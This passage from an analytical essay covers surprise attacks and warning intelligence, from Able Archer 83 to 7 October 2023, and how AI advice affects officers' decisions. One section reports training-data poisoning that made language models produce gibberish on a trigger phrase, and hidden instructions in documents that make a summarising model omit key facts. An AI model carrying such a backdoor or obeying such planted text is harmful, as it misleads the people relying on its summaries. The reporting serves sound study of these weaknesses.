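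Both sides took steps of this kind in the early 1980s. NATO prepared to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, officially to counter new Soviet missiles. The Soviets calculated that these would cut Moscow's warning of an attack to about eight minutes, from about 30 for missiles launched from the United States. Their estimate assumed a range of 2,500 kilometres, but the missile's actual range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from its planned bases. The Soviet navy reduced the time that submarines on duty needed to launch their missiles from four hours in 1980 to 20 minutes by the mid-1980s.

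A precaution like the navy's makes a country less vulnerable, which gives it less reason to strike first. In the example, if better readiness reduced the harm of being struck from 100 to 80, the threshold for striking first would rise from 60% to 75%. But missiles that can launch in 20 minutes are also more useful for launching a surprise attack, and an opponent may see only that threat. Moving submarines out to sea reassures the country that owns them, but a country about to start a war would also have good reason to do it.

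### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. Some Soviet officers might have mistaken it for preparations to attack. Tension was already high. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and the first Pershing II missiles were due within weeks.

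Unlike earlier versions, the 1983 exercise tested new release procedures and took NATO's forces, on paper, from normal readiness through several alert stages to a general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. But the White House kept Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise so that Moscow would recognise it as a rehearsal.

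According to the board, Soviet and allied forces reacted on an unparalleled scale. Soviet units moved nuclear weapons from storage to delivery units by helicopter, and air forces suspended nearly all flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The Soviets also flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions and told KGB stations in Western Europe to look for signs of an impending attack. The exercise may have looked more suspicious because Soviet doctrine held that NATO would use a large training manoeuvre as cover for an attack.

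Major General Leonard Perroots, then the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had gone on higher alert and recommended that American forces not raise their readiness in response. In Schelling's terms, he prevented a second round of precautions. A matching American alert would have given Soviet observers another sign of attack, this time involving real aircraft as well as exercise messages.

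The board calls this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". Perroots did not know how widespread the Soviet alert was, and nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear a first strike. US intelligence learned the extent of the alert only two weeks after the exercise ended. Leaving aircraft at normal readiness would have been a serious mistake if the Soviet Union had been about to attack. His choice still seems right given what he knew, since a partial alert during a NATO exercise had a more likely explanation than a Soviet attack. He later came to believe that the two sides had narrowly avoided war, and a letter he wrote on retiring in January 1989 led to the board's study.

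US intelligence agencies, however, had concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and their estimates described talk of war as propaganda. The board thought these judgments far too confident and wanted analysts to weigh several explanations. Reagan's former national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that he had found it hard to believe that the Soviets feared an American first strike, because he knew how preposterous the idea was. The KGB's premise and McFarlane's doubt had the same weakness, since both relied on a fixed idea of how the other side thought.

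### Did the war scare happen?

Miles argues that Able Archer never brought the world close to nuclear war. He uses records from several Warsaw Pact countries and interviews with Soviet officers. His main evidence is that RYaN was unfinished, reports on the exercise were calm, and the Politburo is not known to have responded.

In Miles's account, RYaN was still a research project in 1983, with years of work ahead. A KGB research institute housed it, and the services were still debating which indicators to use. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told his East German colleagues that the central decisions had not yet been taken. The final list of 292 indicators came only in 1986. East Germany's spymaster, Markus Wolf, thought the whole effort a waste of time. Miles concludes that Soviet leaders would not have started a nuclear war on the advice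 of such a system.

Warsaw Pact officers also knew a good deal about the exercise. An East German overview described the scenario in advance and stressed that the nuclear phase did not reflect NATO's actual view of the world situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page on Able Archer. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war. The Politburo discussed only domestic matters at its meeting on 15 November, although it had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down.

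Miles traces the story of a near-war mainly to Gordievsky, who told versions of it in several books. Gordievsky said that Moscow sent an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but no copy has turned up in the archives. Several later writers repeated his account, so their books don't independently confirm it.

This is a strong case against a near-war, but it doesn't show that Soviet leaders had no fear of attack. The February 1983 orders to collect warning signs went out long before anyone finished the list of indicators, and officials could read alarming cables without a working computer. Miles also treats VRYaN as another name for RYaN and does not discuss the scores that the 1990 study describes. If both accounts are right, the KGB may have had a working index of national strength and a separate, unfinished system for processing warning signs, but the available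 evidence doesn't settle this.

The two accounts also disagree about the Soviet alert. Miles says it ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear use, which would be very odd if the Soviets feared a disguised attack. The board says only that the Soviets had evidently withdrawn the alert by 11 November, and that flights were suspended until the 10th. If the later dates are right, Miles's argument is much weaker. Miles also suggests that the alert was partly meant to remind Washington of Soviet readiness, but the board says many of the steps were secret, and those would have done little to serve that purpose.

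Later interviews are also hard to weigh. In 1991 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev denied that the Soviet leadership had considered war imminent. But the board cites a report that he called war "imminent" in 1984 and compared the situation to the weeks before the German invasion. He may have changed his mind, one of the reports may be wrong, or he may not have wanted to admit in 1991 that he had been afraid.

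The board's conclusion is more cautious than the popular story. It considered the fear genuine among at least some Soviet leaders and thought that some forces were preparing to preempt or counter a NATO strike, but it admitted that the depth of the leaders' concern about Able Archer was "difficult to gauge". They may have feared an attack in the coming years and still recognised Able Archer as a familiar exercise. That reading fits most of the evidence on both sides, including a 1981 remark by Andropov, found by Miles in East German files, that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

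Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, calls the article a major contribution but doubts that Able Archer is a good test of whether nuclear peace is stable. He asks how much "kindling" there was in 1983 and how powerful a "match" the exercise was. If Soviet officers knew the script, their calm is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to something unexpected.

Torigian suggests that an incident on 26 September 1983 may be more revealing. A Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgement. The details remain controversial, but if this version is right, Soviet officers rejected a machine's direct warning of attack partly because they thought an attack unlikely. They evidently thought an American first strike much less likely than VRYAN's premise implied.

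The belief in a war scare had consequences even if the scare was exaggerated. Reagan wrote in his diary that November that the Soviets were so afraid of being attacked that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. According to Torigian, this belief helped persuade Reagan to seek a more stable relationship with Moscow.

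## Why do surprise attacks succeed against well-informed defenders?

A defender can miss a real attack despite having excellent intelligence about it, as Israel did in 1973 and again in 2023. The KGB made the opposite mistake in the early 1980s, when it gathered signs of an attack that nobody was preparing. In 2022, US intelligence foresaw Russia's invasion of Ukraine but misjudged how the war would go.

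### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur. Months earlier, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Yom Kippur War 50 years on*, the Egyptian informant Ashraf Marwan had given the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Egyptian army's master plan for crossing the Suez Canal. By early October Israel could also see troops massing on both fronts, and it learned that the Soviet Union was flying its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria.

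Military intelligence interpreted these signs through a theory that Israelis later called "the Concept". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and Syria would not fight without Egypt. The theory was reasonable at first, because it matched what Egyptian leaders were saying in private. But in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat dropped the condition and chose a limited war, in which his troops would stay near the canal under the cover of air-defence missiles. Israeli analysts kept the theory anyway. When the Egyptian army announced an exercise for 1 October, they assumed its preparations were part of that exercise.

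Israel's leaders also relied on secret listening devices. According to the Wilson Quarterly (2014), these picked up Egyptian telephone calls and even conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. Prime Minister Golda Meir and Defence Minister Moshe Dayan were certain that they would be warned of any attack this way, but they did not know that the devices were off. Egypt had obtained one, and officials restricted the others to avoid exposing them too. From June, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, the devices ran only intermittently, with a maintenance test of a few hours every few weeks. Only Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, could order their activation.

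A silent sensor is reassuring only if it is working. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 30% and expects working sensors to detect four out of five attacks. If the sensors are on and detect nothing, the chance falls to about 8%, but if they are off, it stays at 30%.

*The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) treats this confusion as the missing explanation for why Israel mobilised late despite having so much information. In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Raz asks whether Zeira deliberately misled his superiors and how likely the devices were to produce a useful warning. The second question is hard to answer because few Egyptians knew the date of the attack until shortly before it.

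Just before midnight on 5 October, Marwan told the head of the Mossad that the attack would come the next day. In the morning Meir approved a large mobilisation but refused a preemptive air strike, largely because she feared losing American support. Israel expected the attack around sunset, but it came at two in the afternoon, before most reservists had reached the front. People analysed the intelligence, although the listening devices automated part of its collection.

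### February 2022

In the autumn of 2021, US agencies noticed a Russian build-up near Ukraine. Unlike Israel in 1973, they had good evidence of the enemy leader's intentions. By early December, US officials were describing Russian plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in the new year. Despite the false alarm that spring, when Russia had massed troops there without invading, US analysts judged that this time was different.

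Others doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine. In late January President Volodymyr Zelensky said he saw no greater threat than in the previous spring, and he worried that talk of war would cause panic and damage the economy. French intelligence thought Russia would not invade because the losses from conquering Ukraine would be too heavy. It was largely right about the losses, but Vladimir Putin evidently expected an easier war.

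The Americans made the reverse mistake. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later admitted he had been wrong to doubt the Ukrainians' will to fight. Six months earlier, US agencies had overrated the Afghan army, which may have made them more pessimistic about Ukraine's. The agencies had counted Russian tanks and aircraft accurately, but the counts did not include morale, leadership or poor Russian planning.

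The United States published much of its intelligence, threatened sanctions and sent Ukraine anti-tank missiles, but ruled out sending troops. Ukraine called up reservists only in the last days before the invasion, although its forces had moved many aircraft and air-defence launchers by the time the first missiles landed on 24 February. The warning did not prevent the invasion but made it less effective.

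Public accounts credit the warning to satellites, intercepted communications and human sources. Rhombus Power, a Californian company, says its AI predicted the invasion four months ahead with 80% certainty. One successful prediction, publicised afterwards, is weak evidence of skill, and there is no public evidence that the US assessment depended on it. Maven's known role in locating Russian equipment came after the invasion began.

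### 7 October 2023

Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza, attacked southern Israel on the morning of 7 October 2023, killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, had obtained versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022, according to *What went wrong?* (2025), Michigan Public's coverage of an inquiry by the agency. The Conversation, citing The New York Times, describes a 40-page version that included a rocket barrage, drones to knock out border cameras and automated weapons, and gunmen on paragliders. Israeli officers called it "Jericho Wall". In an email quoted by the US research institute IDA, an analyst in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, warned that it was "no longer a plan only on paper" because Hamas had practised it. IDA identifies the analyst only as "V".

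The army nevertheless assumed that Hamas was "neither interested nor preparing for a large-scale war", according to its own summary, quoted in NPR's *Israeli military cites 'fundamental misunderstanding' of Hamas ahead of Oct. 7 attack* (2025). The Shin Bet never turned the plan into a "reference threat", a scenario for analysts to prepare for and compare with new reports. Its staff therefore did not connect weak signs from the summer of 2023 with the plan (Israel Hayom, 2025).

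The night before Hamas invaded Israel, officers received at least five warning signs, including newly activated SIM cards and suspicious movements in Hamas's rocket deployment. According to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*, they found a plausible explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before. The Shin Bet counted 45 SIM cards and dismissed them because a similar number had been activated at the same time a year earlier. At 3:03 a.m., it still told other agencies that the signs could point to an offensive.

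About half an hour later, the head of Southern Command raised the possibility of a surprise raid. But commanders wanted to avoid tank movements or aircraft launches that might provoke Hamas, as Israel National News reports from a revised inquiry. They also wanted to protect their intelligence sources, though investigators later concluded that commanders could have improved readiness without exposing those sources. In both 1973 and 2023, Israel protected its sources so carefully that it got less use from them when it needed them most.

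Shlomi Binder, then at the army's Operations Division, wanted two drones to search the border area, but one broke down and the other launched too late to help. He scheduled a General Staff meeting for 8:30 a.m., according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*, but Hamas attacked at about 6:30. The garrison at the border base of Nahal Oz was at about half its weekday strength. Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* traces this to a five-year-old policy based on the assumption that terrorists would strike only on weekdays.

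The details of that night may not be fully reliable. Ynetnews reports that the army disqualified the Operations Division's first inquiry, and that a review panel found that investigators often lacked expertise and that key inquiries looked too narrowly at particular hours. The army declared its investigations complete on 4 October 2026 and commended V., according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). Three days later, critics were still waiting for a state commission of inquiry, Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* Such a commission could examine political leaders as well as officers.

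### Did AI contribute to Israel's surprise?

Two unnamed former commanders told The Washington Post that Unit 8200's intense focus on AI was a significant reason Hamas's October 2023 attack came as a surprise. By then, 60% of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier, and it had cut Arabic specialists. Critics said it had also become harder for junior analysts to warn senior commanders. One analyst who had flagged Hamas's plans could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time.

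Senior officials also received reports that did not show whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm, which made it hard to judge how far to trust the finding. The same article describes the Gospel and Lavender, two programs that helped find targets, but nothing in it suggests that they assessed the danger of an attack.

Retired general Roni Numa, who heads the inquiry into the handling of Jericho Wall, made a related complaint in July 2026. Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened* (2026) reports his shock that "very serious people" thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and Palestinian culture.

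These accounts give good reason to think that reorganisation weakened Israel's ability to interpret the intelligence it collected, but they don't show that software caused the surprise. According to Zitun, in *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*, intelligence officers dismissed the invasion plan as unrealistic in 2018, before the unit's most enthusiastic supporter of AI took command in 2021. Humans also dismissed V.'s warning and the signs on the last night. No one has published a finding that a program rated those signs as harmless.

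Jones and Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, also criticise the reliance on technical intelligence, but emphasise that the agencies deferred to the assumptions of the prime minister's office. Better software would have done little to change that deference.

### Explaining away the evidence

An analyst can explain away almost any single sign of an attack, because almost every preparation also has an innocent use. Hamas had activated SIM cards before without attacking, which made another activation a weaker sign, but how much weaker depends on how often this had happened.

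Suppose Hamas activates the cards before every large attack, and the chance of such an attack on an average night is 1 in 5,000. If the cards also come on during one ordinary night a year, an activation raises the chance to about 7%. If they come on during one ordinary night a month, it raises the chance to only about 0.6%. Published accounts mention earlier activations but not how often they happened, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer.

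If four more signs are independent and each is twice as likely before an attack as at other times, together they multiply the odds of an attack by 16. The probability then rises from 0.6% to about 9%, which could justify waking a garrison. But a single Hamas exercise might have produced all five signs, in which case the increase would be much smaller. Officers who explain each sign separately don't estimate the combined increase in either case.

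Hindsight makes deciding whether to raise an alert look easier than it was. Inquiries examine the night before an attack in detail, but nobody investigates the many nights when similar signs led to nothing. To judge whether five warning signs should have caused an alert, investigators would also need to count the nights when five signs appeared and no attack followed.

### False alarms, staged routine and changed dates

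In the spring of 1973, Israel's chief of staff raised readiness because he feared an Egyptian attack. Military intelligence had called war unlikely, and no attack came. The analysts gained standing even though their theory was mistaken, which made it harder to argue for another costly alert in October. Warning fatigue, the weaker response that follows repeated false alarms, can therefore affect leaders who sensibly judge their advisers by results.

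An enemy can produce this fatigue on purpose by staging the same preparations again and again. In the river example, bridging equipment moved forward before 90% of attacks and in 5% of ordinary weeks, and the enemy attacked in 2% of weeks. If the enemy holds more bridging exercises, the same alert becomes much less informative:

| Ordinary weeks with equipment forward | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack after an alert |
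|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 27% |
| 15% | 6 | 11% |
| 45% | 2 | 4% |

This deception works even on a perfectly calibrated model, because the alert really has become weaker evidence of an attack. The enemy has used fuel and soldiers' time to make it so. The defender's best response is to look for signs that distinguish a real attack from an exercise, such as live ammunition or blood supplies. US officials reported blood supplies near Ukraine in January 2022.

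Hamas also changed the routine at the border before its attack. It revived violent protests there in the preceding month, then kept the border completely quiet for the last 24 hours. One duty officer told investigators that he had nothing to write in his daily report. Zitun reports that investigators consider the protests a deception and that intelligence had not flagged the quiet as suspicious.

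Postponed attacks cause a different problem, because they make correct warnings look false. Hamas considered carrying out its plan as early as May 2021, according to DW, and the pandemic later delayed it. Minutes of Hamas meetings, which The New York Times published in 2024, describe an attack planned for the autumn of 2022 and then put off. If the SIM cards that were switched on that autumn were part of those preparations, the precedent that reassured the Shin Bet a year later was a postponed attack. Nobody has shown this publicly, but an analyst would want to check the possibility before recording a false alarm.

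In 2022, US officials named 16 February as a possible date for a Russian invasion of Ukraine. On 15 February, Russia announced that some troops were returning to base and released footage of departing tanks. For a week, the American warning looked wrong to many people. US officials stood by it because their intelligence showed more Russian troops arriving.

### Which mistakes would a learned model share?

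A program trained on past attacks has very few examples to learn from. Hamas had governed Gaza for about 850 weeks by October 2023 without launching a mass ground invasion. Under a common statistical rule, an event that has never happened in n trials could still have a chance of up to about 3/n per trial, at the 95% confidence level. Here that is about 0.35% a week, or 17% a year. The quiet record was therefore compatible with both a negligible risk and a serious one, even assuming the risk stayed constant, and a model trained only on that record could not distinguish between them.

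Adding attacks from other countries gives the program more examples, but they may be misleading. Egypt in 1973 and Hamas in 2023 had different weapons, leaders and aims. A model trained on wars won by the side with more tanks would also have predicted that Russia would take Kyiv quickly, unless its data reflected morale and competence.

Learned models also inherit the beliefs of the people who wrote their training data. A language model summarising a decade of Israeli reports would repeatedly encounter the claim that Hamas was deterred. The repetition might make the claim look better supported, even though most of the reports relied on the same theory.

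An enemy who changes methods will cause trouble for both programs and people. Israeli officers had developed a set of warning signs for a raid by the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force. Israel Hayom (2024) reports that the key sign was that the fighters' phone signals would disappear as they entered tunnels near the border. But Hamas crossed above ground, and after the attack had begun, the chief of staff's first question to the division commander was still about a tunnel. A model trained on earlier Hamas raids, such as those of 2014, would probably also have given tunnels too much weight.

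The phones may not even have provided good coverage. Israel Hayom reports that intelligence closely monitored the Nukhba, while Ynetnews reports that Unit 8200 deliberately did not track lower-ranking commanders and operatives. If the second account is right, no program could have learned much from their phones.

Hamas also attacked Israel's sensors. Israel National News reported that drones disabled Israeli observation systems along the border, but a source told Israel Hayom (2025) that Hamas's suicide drones caused no significant damage. The two reports may refer to different drones. A program that treats missing footage from a disabled camera as evidence of no enemy activity would make the error Meir and Dayan made in 1973.

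### Which mistakes might it correct?

Disabled sensors are among the easier problems to fix. Software can show when each camera last sent a picture and raise an alarm when several cameras suddenly stop sending. A program that measures normal activity could also flag unusual silence if its developers set it to look for decreases as well as increases, though it would produce some false alarms on holidays.

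A program could also have counted how often SIM cards had come on in the past and considered that sign together with the other four. It would keep checking the signs in the same way after repeated warnings, but officers who tire of the warnings may raise its alarm threshold or stop reading its messages.

The greatest advantage of AI may be that it can keep comparing new reports with a plan obtained years earlier, even as officers change jobs. It might have detected that Hamas's exercises matched one step of the Jericho Wall plan after another. But someone would have had to enter the plan as a possible threat and give the program access to the reports. Because of secrecy, Israeli officers received only fragments of the intelligence on the night before the attack. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reports that even the chief of staff had not known about Jericho Wall.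 A program subject to these restrictions would have lacked the same information.

### Deceiving image recognition and language models

An image-recognition model learns which shapes, textures and surroundings accompany a label such as "launcher" in its training pictures. A wooden decoy can reproduce those patterns well enough for the model to label it a launcher, and netting can hide a real launcher by breaking them up. Defenders can check the picture against heat or radar readings, since a wooden launcher has no warm engine. The enemy can respond by adding heaters and metal reflectors, which make decoys more convincing but also more expensive.

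Russia placed car tyres on the wings of parked bombers, and a US Central Command official said in 2024 that this makes aircraft hard for many image-recognition models to identify. In June 2025, footage of a Ukrainian drone attack on Russian air bases showed tyres on some of the targeted bombers. Human pilots guided many of those drones, so the tyres may have confused software without fooling a person watching through a camera. The drone maker Ihor Matviyuk said that ordinary camouflage also still hides many targets from automatic drones in Ukraine.

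Language models are vulnerable to false text because they usually can't check it against the world. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by a pro-Russian network in about a third of their answers. Researchers writing in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* later that year found such claims in only 5% of answers to their own questions. They suspected that chatbots repeat propaganda mostly when little else has been written about a subject. This would be a serious weakness in warning intelligence, since reliable reports on secret preparations in a remote border area are scarce.

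False data can also enter a model during training. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number needed hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger ones were trained on far more text. The experiment did not test whether planted documents could make a model quietly underrate an attack, which is much harder than making it produce gibberish.

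An enemy might also hide instructions in a document that a staff officer asks a model to summarise, for example telling the model not to mention bridging equipment. In October 2025, researchers from several AI companies tested 12 published defences against this and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence, as a capable intelligence service would, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. None of these experiments involved a classified military system, so they are better evidence of how such deception works than of how likely it is to succeed in war.

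An ordinary code word can sometimes hide an attack plan from surveillance. Hamas members often said "batikh", Arabic for watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and an Israeli system could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit, according to The Washington Post. Even perfect transcription would not solve this problem. Flagging every mention would overwhelm analysts with false alarms, while ignoring the word would miss real references to bombs. An Arabic speaker who knew the callers might tell the difference.

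## How do frightened or hurried people treat a machine's advice?

An Arabic speaker can correct a program that mistakes a bomb for a watermelon, but only if they have time to listen to the call and the confidence to disagree with the software. Frightened or hurried people may have neither. They can make four kinds of error when a machine advises them, and reducing one may make another worse.

Some people accept wrong advice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. This bias can lead an officer to act on a false recommendation, or to do nothing because the software raised no alarm. Other people reject correct advice because they distrust software, even when they have good reason to think it more reliable than the alternative. Researchers call this algorithm aversion.

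People may also stay too close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people spin a wheel of numbers and then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the number 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A program's estimate usually contains more information than a number from a wheel, so moving towards it is often sensible, but staying near it after better evidence arrives is a mistake. For example, a commander who first sees a 70% chance of attack on a screen may lower the estimate only to 50% when later reports justify 30%.

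Finally, a leader may cite the machine's advice to justify a choice he has already made. The advice then only makes the choice look better supported. Language models make this easy because they can give different answers to the same question. If 20% of a model's answers support an attack, and the answers are independent, a leader who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one supporting answer to show his colleagues.

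### How pressure could strengthen these errors

Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn in *AI Decision Support Systems* that officers under time pressure can hardly verify an AI system's recommendations independently. If a check takes ten minutes and the decision is due in three, the officer has to accept or reject the advice unchecked, probably based on his earlier opinion of the software. A deadline should also strengthen anchoring, since people tend to start from the number they have and adjust it step by step, and they stop sooner when they have less time. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins cites an argument that stopping early can be reasonable, given the effort of thinking.

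A heavy workload has a similar effect. An officer with twenty alerts on his screen may stop opening the pictures behind them or start ignoring the alerts altogether.

Fear of blame can lead people either to follow a machine's advice or to reject it. Suppose software warns of an attack at dawn, and the duty officer thinks there is a 30% chance that it is right. Ignoring a correct warning would do 100 units of damage to his career. Waking the brigade for nothing would do only 20, because he could say that he followed the system. The expected damage is 30 units if he ignores the warning and 14 if he follows it, so he follows it. That may also be the best choice for the brigade, but he made it to protect himself. Now suppose the software recommends a strike near a school, and he thinks it is 80% likely to be right. If a wrong strike would do 100 units of damage to his career and a missed target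 only 10, the expected damage is 20 units if he follows the advice and 8 if he refuses, so he refuses.

The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* warns that AI could shield leaders from accountability, because anyone who followed its advice can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. It adds that stress and fatigue already make leaders more likely to take mental shortcuts. The article is commentary, but the incentive to use AI as cover is easy to recognise.

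Conformity can hide a group's reliance on a machine's advice. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the room had just given it. In a headquarters, five officers may agree because they have all read the same screen. A sixth who doubts the software then seems to be contradicting five colleagues, although all five are relying on the same source.

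### Nine thousand people and ten aeroplanes

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people use advice in a simple military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten real rounds, each with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

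In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was right, whether it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether they described that adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's AI background increased. They measured background with an index of people's knowledge of AI, their experience with it and how much they had heard about it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest background, peaked at 25%, and dropped to 16% for those with the highest. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

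The pattern is plausible, but the top end of the curve is uncertain. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The 16% therefore depends on few people and on the shape of the fitted curve. Switching also wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The results for people who had done badly in practice are more informative. Those with more AI background apparently had a better sense of when to take the advice. When they changed their answers on the AI's advice, people with little background ended up with the right answer about half the time, and those with the most did so nearly 70% of the time.

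Self-confidence also mattered. Participants who got all five practice rounds wrong switched in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. This suggests that fear could increase reliance on a machine if it makes people doubt their own judgement.

In the five harder rounds, people switched more often, by 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 4.1 after human advice. Pressure seems to have made people rely more on both kinds of adviser. But Horowitz and Kahn changed the time limit and the hidden features together, and the harder rounds always came last, so nobody can tell how much of the increase was due to hurry. Relying more on advice can also be reasonable when a decisive feature is hidden.

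### Cadets, soldiers and officers

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI suggestion in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are out of all trials in those rounds, including those where the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates that cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

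Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were far more prone to distrust than to overreliance. The counts behind this conclusion look doubtful because they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the first answer, although the researchers say they included only rounds in which it disagreed. With 702 civilians, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be only about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, yet the analysis covers 1,592. If rounds with agreement were included, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept his answer would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in themselves, without distrusting the software.

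The cadets switched nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser was well tested, and whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference. The researchers see this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, although the "tested" advisers in this experiment were right no more often than the others. In a real headquarters, the same habit would make officers vulnerable to a supplier that exaggerates its tests.

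Israeli data point more clearly towards distrust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a real AI targeting system. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would do a lot of collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

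This is important evidence against the view that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes. It also fits the calculation about blame, since officers would least like to answer for a wrong strike on civilians. Yet reluctance to accept a machine's target is an error only if the machine is reliable enough, and extra caution about civilians is often right. Participants in an experiment also don't face a commander who wants many targets quickly. The officers who described 20-second checks of Lavender's targets were talking about work under that kind of pressure. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hasty checks are probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the error rates its commanders accepted. If that is right, an operator could follow the rules exactly and still approve many wrong targets.

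In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, and 30 minutes to answer questions about it. Fourteen had a tool that could search, summarise and label the articles with AI, while the other 15 had ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts, who took almost four hours on average, set the standard for correct answers.

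The soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for those without it, and their probability estimates were closer to the experts'. The advantage was clearest for short factual questions, such as how many people had been injured. The researchers found no significant benefit for questions that called for an argument. The soldiers with AI were no more confident in their judgements than the others. Using AI under time pressure can therefore be the right response. However, the sample was small, one of the researchers works for the AI company Aleph Alpha, and the experiment did not test what happens when the tool is wrong.

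In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, varying the features of the AI systems he described to them. The officers said they had more trust in AI for strategic decisions when it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left humans some control and came under international oversight. These answers show what officers think they ought to trust, but they are much weaker evidence of what the same officers would do during a missile alert in the middle of the night.

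### Hurry is easier to study than fear

None of the aircraft or intelligence experiments frightened anyone. Participants who had seven seconds to identify a drawing of an aircraft were hurried, but they knew they were in no danger. The US Air Force's DASH 3 planning experiment came somewhat closer. Colonel John Ohlund told Breaking Defense (2026) that operators "have to be stressed", so the organisers put them under time pressure. That pressure may partly explain why the human plans did so much worse than those of the best software, whose developers had also carefully prepared the data in advance. But DASH 3 compared people with software and did not measure whether stressed people relied more on software.

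Older research on threat provides indirect evidence. In 1987 the Israeli psychologist Giora Keinan had 101 students solve problems on a computer with no time limit, and threatened some of the students with painful electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to answer before looking at all the alternatives, and they considered them less systematically.

If officers react as Keinan's students did, fear should make them settle sooner on whatever answer they already have. If that answer came from a machine, fear would strengthen automation bias and anchoring. An officer who already believed that an attack was coming would be slower to notice a machine's evidence to the contrary. The students had no AI adviser, so this is an inference, but it would explain how fear can lead to both too much and too little reliance on a machine's advice.

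### The *Vincennes* and Stanislav Petrov

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner. All 290 people on board died.

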